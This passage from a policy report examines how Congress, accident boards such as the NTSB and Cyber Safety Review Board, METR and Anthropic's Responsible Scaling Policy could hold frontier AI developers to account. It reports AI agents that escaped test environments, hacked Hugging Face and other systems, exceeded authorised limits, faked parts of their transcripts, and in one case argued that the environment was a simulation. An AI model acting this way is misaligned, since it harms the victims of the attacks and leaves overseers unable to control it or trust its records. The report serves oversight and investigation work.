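A civil suit is more useful if the committee still wants the information, because a judge can order the company to hand it over and penalise it until it does. A 1978 law lets the Senate bring such suits through its own lawyers, without the Justice Department. The House has no such law but has sued after passing a resolution. In theory, either chamber can also send its sergeant-at-arms to arrest a witness, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

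The Senate last used its 1978 law against Backpage, a classified-advertising website that carried ads for sex trafficking. In 2015 a subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for records of how the site screened its ads, and he refused. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to sue him, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The records showed that Backpage deleted words suggesting the person for sale was a child, then ran the ads. The subcommittee published its report in January 2017, about fifteen months after the subpoena. The law worked well against a company determined to resist, but a frontier AI developer can release several generations of models in fifteen months.

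### The legislative purpose requirement

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court inferred Congress's power to compel evidence in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), after the brother of a former attorney general ignored a Senate subpoena. The Court reasoned that a legislature can't legislate wisely without information, and that people who have it don't always volunteer it.

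This reasoning also limits the power, because a committee may not compel evidence for any other purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to tell the House Un-American Activities Committee which of his acquaintances had been Communists. The Court held that Congress may not expose people for the sake of exposure or act as a law enforcement agency, and that a committee must make clear how its questions relate to its subject.

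In practice the limit is weak. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a college teacher who had refused similar questions, and declined to examine the committee's motives. The Court went further in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), barring judges from blocking a congressional subpoena that falls within the legitimate legislative sphere. It called for closer scrutiny in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), but only because the committees wanted a sitting president's personal papers. An AI company would find it very hard to show that its safety practices have nothing to do with possible legislation.

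Companies, unlike individuals, can't refuse a committee's demands on the ground that complying would incriminate them. They also can't withhold documents because they contain trade secrets, although committees often negotiate over these. When Senator Josh Hawley investigated chatbots' conversations with children, he told companies that they could discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Such an agreement depends largely on goodwill, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they disclose in the course of legislative work. A frontier developer could reasonably worry about this, since details of how an agent escaped a test environment might help another agent escape or help a competitor.

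### Twenty-three questions for OpenAI

House Democrats sent three letters on August 10, 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations during security tests. Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led all three. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), which contained 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and a request that OpenAI publish its logs of the Hugging Face attack. The deadline was August 24. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported a similar demand to Anthropic.

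Many of the questions concerned what people at OpenAI had known and decided, a subject METR had agreed to leave out of its investigation. The members asked whether anyone had warned the company about such an incident, when it first learned that its models could escape their test environments, and whether it had told any government agency. They also asked how many times in the past year an agent used inside OpenAI had exceeded its authorised limits.

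In two questions, the members asked whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The first asked how OpenAI had classified the models involved, who had made that decision, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. The second concerned a model released in February 2026, which OpenAI had rated high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that the framework prescribed, on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The members asked what OpenAI was doing to comply now that its models clearly had such autonomy. An internal safety committee could have asked the same questions, but the public would probably not have seen the answers.

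Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late. Neither supplied the logs.

OpenAI referred the members to its conference talk, its blog post, METR's findings and technical reports from two other companies. Casar (2026) called this insufficient and noted that OpenAI had not said how it classified the models, whether monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, or what had happened to the credentials the agents took. In a footnote, OpenAI had acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June but did not describe or count them. Casar also objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs to the public.

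The reply contained some useful information. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company was working toward systems that could stop a misbehaving agent without waiting for a person. At the time, alerts went to staff, who paused the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Anthropic's reply disclosed more awkward details. Casar's response (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest of its three incidents took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In one incident, the model Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then argued its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. But Anthropic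 did not say how often its internally deployed models had exceeded their limits over the past year.

Casar gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full, and neither appears to have published a further reply. California's attorney general, who unlike Casar could subpoena OpenAI, later got at least a number on a similar question. The state's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control.

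### Why the minority could only ask

In Casar's third letter, nineteen members urged the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would "answer questions under oath" (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They had to ask Johnson because members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. He called the meeting very good and productive and described a "light touch" framework for AI.

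The House and Senate give the powers to force disclosure to committees, and the majority party has the chair and most of the votes on nearly every committee. A letter from 29 members writing on their own initiative has no more legal force than a letter from one. The law against lying to Congress covers unsworn statements in a committee's investigation, but it is less clear that it covers answers to such letters.

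*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) describes tools available to the minority party, including rights under each chamber's rules, procedural tactics that give it leverage, information from other sources, and reports of its own. But the paper focuses mainly on investigations of the executive branch, and some of the strongest tools don't work on companies. For example, a 1928 law lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee demand information, but only from federal agencies.

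The minority can also win a vote if a few members of the majority join it. In July 2025, three Republicans on a House subcommittee joined Democrats to pass Summer Lee's motion to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Lee later signed the OpenAI letter. AI might have been a promising subject for another such vote, because members of both parties were concerned about the July incidents. A week before Casar's letters, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

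Hawley had a stronger position than any of the Democrats because he was a Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On September 9 he opened an investigation of OpenAI with 16 questions and a broad request for documents, due on October 1. He said the company had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. Curi first reported the investigation. On the same day Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a separate letter about restrictions on outside investigators, among other things (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Because Blumenthal is a Democrat, his letter was a request, while Hawley's might have led to a subpoena.

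OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer to either senator. A chair can also choose not to escalate. In 2025, Hawley invited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to testify about chatbots. Zuckerberg declined, and Hawley responded with another request for documents.

### What changes on January 3

Democrats will have majorities in both houses when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, decide which hearings to hold and which subpoenas to issue, and control most of the committees' staff budgets. Casar could ask OpenAI the same 23 questions again, and a committee that agreed with him could require the company to answer.

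In his August letter, he referred to "OpenAI's culpability", which on its own sounds like a matter for a prosecutor. A committee that wanted to subpoena the company would be wise to cite a bill instead. That shouldn't be hard, since he also called for federal guardrails in the letter.

Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, keep a running list of what lawmakers say they will investigate. Many of the statements from late November concern Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Its board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after pressure from President Trump, while lawmakers were asking whether the company had complied with limits on exports to China. These plans and demands, and Casar's earlier one, include:

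- Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised "a swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation into business malfeasance by NVIDIA". He also wants to examine "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that Democrats would "wield their full power to investigate any wrongdoing" by the administration and Nvidia's executives.
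- Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang, other executives and the board "still owe Congress answers" about export controls.
- Senator Andy Kim said that Huang, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary "must also testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee".
- Senator Ruben Gallego wants Congress to "investigate what stock positions took place before the announcement" of Huang's return.
- Casar and his cosigners said in August that Congress must "conduct a full investigation into this incident", meaning the Hugging Face attack.

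Democrats are also likely to examine whether households are paying for the power supply that data centres need, according to *No Matter Who Wins, Telecom, Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

Most of these inquiries would reveal little about how frontier developers test and contain their models. An investigation into chip smuggling might produce dramatic hearings without anyone asking whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. Committees have limited time, and Democrats can make a better story out of Nvidia's dealings with Trump than out of monitoring software.

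Nvidia's case also shows that companies respond when the majority party is interested, whichever party that is. Republican committee chairs had arranged to interview Huang in private on December 1, and their spokesperson said his reinstatement "changes nothing". Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that Nvidia's chips had been smuggled to China, just before the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). However, the committee dropped Lutnick from the witness list for a Senate hearing that week. On December 4 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, was still asking two Republican chairs to call him, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026).

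Democrats would still have trouble enforcing subpoenas if they won a majority. Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute contempt of Congress, and it might not want to help Democrats pursue a company the president favours. Civil suits avoid the department but take months. Hawley would also lose his chair, and a Democrat would have to decide whether to continue his investigation.

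### A committee just for AI

Several Democrats want to give AI its own committee. Their proposals differ mainly in which chamber it would belong to.

In the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu are leading the push for a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular purpose. The committee would have subpoena power, and Jeffries is open to the idea, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). In 2024, Johnson and Jeffries set up a weaker body, a 24-member task force on AI led by Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It could write a report but not legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* (2024).

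Senator Ruben Gallego made the most detailed of the Senate proposals in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about self-improving AI. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego) describes a committee whose membership and leadership both parties would share. The committee would have subpoena power and hold hearings on subjects including national security, jobs, children, elections and energy. It would also produce "actionable legislative recommendations", which suggests that other committees would still write the bills. Senator Ben Ray Luján wants a similar committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

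Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, prefers a joint committee with members from both houses. He would make it bipartisan and also strengthen the existing committees' oversight, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also supports a joint committee and points to the danger of AI systems that automate AI research, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

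A select committee on AI is attractive because a single incident may concern half a dozen committees. Its members and staff would have time to learn the subject, and a company would find it harder to give each committee a different partial answer. Judging by precedent, though, it probably wouldn't write legislation. The House's select committee on China, for instance, investigates and makes recommendations but has no authority over bills. The intelligence committees do have that authority, so a chamber could also grant it to an AI committee.

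Existing committees are likely to resist a select committee on AI. LaCasse identifies the Democrats who already oversee AI on other committees as a possible obstacle in the House. They would give up some control of the issue that many voters care about most, and their chairs may have waited years for the job. Their better argument is that the commerce and judiciary committees can hold a hearing and then amend the law themselves, while a select committee has to persuade somebody else to act. If the existing committees all keep their present powers, a select committee would also add another set of demands for companies to answer. The commission that investigated the 9/11 attacks found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

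In a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, Senator John Hickenlooper tried to reassure the existing committees that a select committee could "complement" their work (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He added that it would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That argument is unlikely to appeal to Republicans, whose cooperation an investigatory committee may need.

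A bare majority can create a select committee in the House, but opponents in the Senate can filibuster the resolution, and overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to have at most 56 Senate seats, so they may need Republican votes. A joint committee would need the approval of both chambers.

All of these were still proposals in early December. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails.

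### What past investigations achieved

Congressional hearings can attract more attention than almost any other kind of inquiry. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before Henry Waxman's House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Television stations replayed the footage for years, and company documents discredited the testimony. But Republicans won the House that November, and the new committee chair ended the investigation. The Justice Department never charged anyone with perjury, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009. An inquiry into OpenAI that starts in 2027 could end the same way if the House changes hands in the 2028 election.

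The House transportation committee had more success with Boeing's 737 MAX. In an 18-month investigation, its staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and showed how Boeing had played down a new flight-control system, partly to avoid expensive pilot training. They published their report in September 2020, and Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft that December. The committee had some advantages that an AI inquiry would lack. Everyone agreed that the crashes were a disaster, accident investigators had already established much of what went wrong, and a regulator could enforce the new rules.

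Congress has fewer people who could do this for AI. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions. Schumer conceded in 2023 that "in many ways, we're starting from scratch" on AI (Jalonick, 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*). If a committee obtained OpenAI's transcripts, its staff would face the same millions of words that METR's three specialists struggled to read. But they could get help from outside experts. LaCasse reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of those specialists, was due to join a closed-door briefing for members of Congress in September, so even an investigation that OpenAI limited can help Congress ask better questions.

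Even when a committee finds the facts, it can't fine a company or order it to change anything. It can refer evidence to prosecutors, embarrass the company or propose a law. In October 2020 a House subcommittee finished a 16-month investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, for which it collected more than a million documents. One of the bills that followed, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would limit how large platforms favour their own products. Six years later, Giella reports, Van Hollen was still asking the Senate to give it full consideration.

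## Accident boards: the NTSB, the Cyber Safety Review Board and proposals for AI

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency of about 400 people, has investigated the causes of plane crashes in the United States since 1967. It also investigates major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. The NTSB can't punish anyone, which is partly why companies cooperate with it. Cybersecurity had a similar but weaker body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, from 2022 to 2025. AI has no such board, though several members of Congress have proposed one.

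### How the NTSB works

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX flying out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the NTSB investigated because its mandate covers every civil aviation accident in the United States, as PolicyRisk explains.

The board did not need Boeing's permission, because its staff can enter an accident site and inspect any records and facilities connected with the accident. The U.S. Code chapter *National Transportation Safety Board* also lets the board demand witnesses and evidence "by subpoena or otherwise". The Code of Federal Regulations gives it first right to the wreckage and sole authority to decide when and how to test the evidence. Other agencies can help gather facts but have no part in deciding the cause. Excluding them from that decision matters because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry,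 may itself have contributed to the accident.

The investigator in charge usually invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to join the inquiry as "parties". Their engineers work alongside the NTSB's staff because they know the aircraft best. The parties cannot send lawyers or insurers. They sign a form stating that taking part is "a privilege and confers no rights or benefits", and the NTSB limits them to the fact-finding phase. They can suggest conclusions, but the board reaches its own.

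Boeing tested this arrangement. It took two months to give investigators the names of the factory workers who handled doors, and did so only after the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained at a Senate hearing. Boeing could find no record of who had removed the panel during production, and it had recorded over the security footage. That June, after a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigation's findings and said it would subpoena whatever else it needed.

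An NTSB investigation ends with the board's members voting in public on the probable cause. In June 2025 they found that workers had put the panel back without its four bolts because Boeing had failed to train, guide and supervise its factory staff adequately. They also criticised the FAA's oversight.

By law, nobody can use any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages, even though the board's finding of cause sounds a lot like blame. A passenger suing Boeing can use the facts that the investigators collected, but has to prove fault with other evidence. So a Boeing engineer can help the board find the cause without giving plaintiffs a conclusion they can use against the company in court.

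### Recommendations that bind no one

The NTSB can't write regulations or impose fines. It sends recommendations to regulators, companies and anyone else who could prevent the next accident. The transportation secretary has to respond within 90 days but can refuse to carry them out.

The NTSB has long reported an acceptance rate above 80% for its safety recommendations. The rate is the share of closed recommendations that received an acceptable response, so an open one does not lower it, however old it is. The board's own staff judge whether each response is acceptable, and they can accept an action other than the one recommended.

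Some NTSB recommendations take decades to be carried out. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for technology that stops a train automatically when the driver misses a signal. Congress required it in 2008, after 25 people died in another collision, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. Homendy, the board's chair, still has to lobby for its ideas. In July 2026 she urged Congress to end a months-long standoff over rival aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

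In Bovens's terms, the NTSB can question and judge a company, but the consequences have to come from the FAA, Congress, customers or the courts. They often do, because the FAA can turn an NTSB recommendation into a rule. AI companies have no federal equivalent of the FAA.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021, and it began work in 2022. It was loosely modelled on the NTSB, but its members were government officials and private-sector experts who kept their day jobs, and it could not compel anyone to cooperate. It completed three reviews, the most important of which concerned Microsoft.

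In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a 2016 key that Microsoft had failed to retire. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let passes signed with it open government and corporate mailboxes too. The State Department noticed the intrusion using activity logs that Microsoft charged extra for.

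The board published its report in spring 2024. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had misinformed the public. In September 2023, after investigating itself, the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for this, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, which had no legal powers. Microsoft still did not know how the key was stolen.

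Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff that if they had to choose between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do Security". The company tied part of its executives' pay to security, and its president told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the board with moving one of the world's most valuable companies to act. He is not neutral, because he led the team that drafted the order creating the board and later served on it. Microsoft had already announced a security programme before the report. In July 2025, Chinese hackers exploited another Microsoft product, SharePoint, through a flaw that the company's first patch had not fully fixed.

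On the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of several of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. He did so in a short memo about "eliminating the misuse of resources", as reported in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, and never finished. The department's AI Safety and Security Board also lost its members, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

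The CSRB does not appear to have been revived since. In May 2025, four Democratic senators wrote to the Department of Homeland Security asking it to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). That September, Greene noted that Trump had kept Biden's order in force but appointed nobody. In 2026, lawmakers who want such a board are proposing to create a new one.

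### Which features matter

The CSRB's fate is the best argument for making an accident board permanent. DHS had foreseen the danger. Its *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the board into law and let it start an inquiry by a two-thirds vote of its members, but Congress did not pass it. A statute does not protect a board completely. Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although the law allows removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. But the NTSB's staff kept working, and the Boeing finding came out the next month.

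Permanent staff also need work between disasters. NTSB staff track old recommendations, look for trends and train people. The CSRB never had enough steady work of this kind, and Greene warns that few organisations can keep a high-performing team waiting for an unknown length of time.

The evidence on compulsion is more mixed. Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena, but the US government was both a victim of the attack and one of Microsoft's biggest customers. A company with less to lose might have refused. Greene wants the board to have a limited power to compel, subject to approval by outside officials, and expects it would seldom need to use that power once companies knew about it. California's subpoenas to OpenAI produced little, but they are weak evidence against his proposal because the state was preparing to sue. A company has less reason to resist a subpoena from a body that can't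 penalise it for what the documents contain.

A subpoena cannot recover a record that a company never made or has erased, as the NTSB found at Boeing. So an accident board also needs rules on what companies must record and keep.

A board can separate fact-finding from blame and still criticise companies by name, as both of these boards did, and the criticism probably made Microsoft act. But companies need to know where their information will end up. During the Salt Typhoon attack, victims worried that CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, would pass what they told it to the CSRB, which CISA managed and funded. The CSRB had no power to punish them, but Greene still spent months assuring them that CISA would not share their information with it. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with criminal investigators than with an agency whose only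 mission was defence.

Conflicts of interest were another weakness. The CSRB's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a senior security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft, so she had to step aside for the Microsoft review. Greene says that members often had to recuse themselves, because the people who understand large technology companies tend to work for them or their rivals. He proposes letting the board add temporary voting members for particular cases. At the NTSB, only the board's members, who are full-time officials, vote on the cause of an accident. Industry experts, such as Boeing's engineers, provide technical information but have no vote.

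Even so, a party can steer investigators toward a convenient explanation. RAND, a research organisation that studied the NTSB at its request in the late 1990s, warned that parties facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest and that the board relied on them too heavily. An AI board would probably rely on its parties even more.

Herr (2024), who leads a cybersecurity programme at the Atlantic Council think tank, told senators not to mistake the CSRB for the final version. The first American body for investigating aviation accidents dates from the 1920s, so the NTSB could learn from decades of predecessors.

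### What METR wants investigators to have

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, METR set out how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. It wants companies to log every serious case of agents defying instructions, and to let outsiders lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Two months earlier, METR had already documented 44 incidents across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

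Investigators would first establish what happened, asking much the same questions that METR later put to OpenAI. They would also check which safeguards were active and test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finding out why the agents acted as they did would be harder. A model might attack a website because its training rewarded it for getting a high score by any means, or because it misunderstood its instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a bad action alone does not prove bad intent, and that researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer instructions won't help much if the training is at fault.

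To find the cause, METR says, investigators need to:

- run all the models involved, to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or have access to the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

For a deeper inquiry, METR would add ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a frontier model would be very expensive, so investigators might have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training.

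METR's inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this list, most obviously because the company had already deactivated the main model. An airline can't scrap the wreckage before the NTSB arrives. AI investigations need a similar rule requiring developers to keep a copy of any model involved in a serious incident, along with its training records.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. Similarly, the NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month and takes a year or more to determine an accident's cause.

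Under METR's proposal, investigations would be much better, but they would still depend on a company's invitation. A company that disliked the terms could refuse.

### Proposals for a standing board

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which Johnson (2026) describes in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. Its leadership would be almost the same as the NTSB's, with five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for five-year terms, and no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would also investigate near misses and gaps in regulation. It would not assign legal fault, and would work separately from any regulator's enforcement.

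Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face may or may not qualify, because it is a private website but the US government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. The board probably could not review the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, or the skipped virus test at Tarn, the invented developer, where no agent hacked anything. The NTSB's wide remit in aviation avoids such arguments, because investigators can go to the scene before they know whether the accident was important.

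On November 18, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a second proposal, this time with support from both parties, which followed a series of technology outages. The bipartisan support matters because opponents in the Senate could filibuster the bill. But neither proposal had become law by early December, and every unfinished bill expires when the new Congress meets on January 3.

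Two other bills could give such a board information, but neither would create one. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* includes an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board", but that board would design tests and best practices, and some of its members would come from AI developers. The bill would also set up a database for voluntary incident reports from companies and researchers. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from the Office of Rep. Moran, would require developers to file an initial report and add details as they learn more. It would allow agencies to share reports with law enforcement, which might lead companies to disclose less in their first reports.

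All of these proposals leave open who would act on an AI board's recommendations. The NTSB can send its recommendations to the FAA, which regulates aviation, but an AI board would have to send them to the companies or to Congress, which has yet to regulate those companies. Microsoft's response to the CSRB suggests that a sufficiently embarrassing report can get a company to act without a regulator, but that is one case, and Microsoft had government contracts to protect.

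### Objections

The NTSB has handled confidential data from manufacturers such as Boeing for decades. An AI board would also have to protect trade secrets, since companies say with some justification that their models and training methods are among the most valuable in the world. The NTSB's treatment of cockpit recordings is a useful precedent. Investigators listen to the whole recording, but the board is barred from releasing the audio and publishes only a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could treat a model's written reasoning the same way. The board would then decide what readers need to see, whereas OpenAI made that decision for METR's report.

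Theft is the greater danger, because a board that held copies of frontier models, or detailed accounts of how agents escape, would attract capable spy agencies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators could reduce the risk by examining models on the developer's premises, as METR did, but they would then have to trust the equipment of the company they were investigating.

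Qualified investigators are also scarce. METR and Redwood Research supplied the team for the Hugging Face inquiry. They also supplied two people who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring systems and published the results in October. METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. If the same small group advises the companies and investigates them, it will eventually have to investigate a failure of something it approved. A government board would have to recruit from this group and from the companies, on government pay. Borrowing engineers through a party system would help, and some could come from the victims. Hugging Face's staff, for example, knew a great deal about the attack and had no reason to protect OpenAI.

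To read the material, METR had to rely on AI assistants built on a model that had taken part in the attack. A board should be able to do better by using models from several developers, comparing their answers and having people check a random sample. A rival company's model may also miss or excuse something, but it is less likely to do so for the same reason. The board would need its own budget for this, so that it did not depend on free computing from the company under investigation.

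Reading the full record is not enough if the agents can change it. METR found fakes in some of the Hugging Face transcripts, and argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as they protect critical security systems. AI agents should not be able to rewrite their logs, just as pilots can't rewrite the flight recorder, and an accident board can't add that protection after an incident.

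The most serious objection is that companies will report less if a report can trigger an investigation. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a developer may be the only one who knows that its agent broke into a system. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach even without an accident board to fear. It learned of the breach in August, according to Johnson, and Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell his government until September 10, in an email to a general inbox.

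Airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents immediately. For lesser mistakes, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA runs the scheme because pilots did not trust the FAA to do so. A similar system for AI could combine compulsory reports of serious incidents, which California's SB 53 already requires, with protection for employees who report near misses in confidence.

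The protection would need careful drafting. The NTSB's rule keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but California is suing OpenAI for civil penalties and a court order, and a copy of that rule might not cover such a suit. A broader rule would make companies more candid with the board, but it would also deny attorneys general the best evidence they are likely to get, when their lawsuits are now among the few ways to penalize an AI company for carelessness.

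## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a company bound by its own rules

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. The policy was meant to make the company act before something went wrong, whereas an accident board starts work afterward. No law required the policy, and no outsider could enforce it. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026 but still delayed a training run nine months later.

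### Thresholds and safeguards

The policy specifies the safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities. Early versions sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of virus laboratories. Most models belonged at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 protection, which had two parts. The deployment standard dealt with misuse, mostly through filters that block dangerous requests. The security standard dealt with theft of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters.

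Anthropic tests its own models and can apply stricter safeguards without proof of danger. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the company's biological safeguards among the decisions that were "very costly to us commercially". He said this in a reply to a critic, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

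The threshold for AI research has proved harder to apply. The worry is that models that do AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer check the results. Under the current definition, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the earlier pace. In the second case, AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

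Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its deployed models together, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates.

### Who decides, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (a senior employee in charge of the policy) decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to show the board their decision and the evidence before going ahead but did not need its permission. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself.

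Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, and a separate policy forbids retaliation against them. Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in early 2026 and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help employees who are unsure whether a late test or a missing filter counts.

The most unusual part of the arrangement is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees in 2023, and they choose their successors. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed it to elect a majority of the board over time. The directors it has elected include Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix.

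In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required itself to brief the trustees regularly. These changes do not let the trustees halt a training run or block a release. They have indirect leverage because they elect directors who can vote to replace the chief executive.

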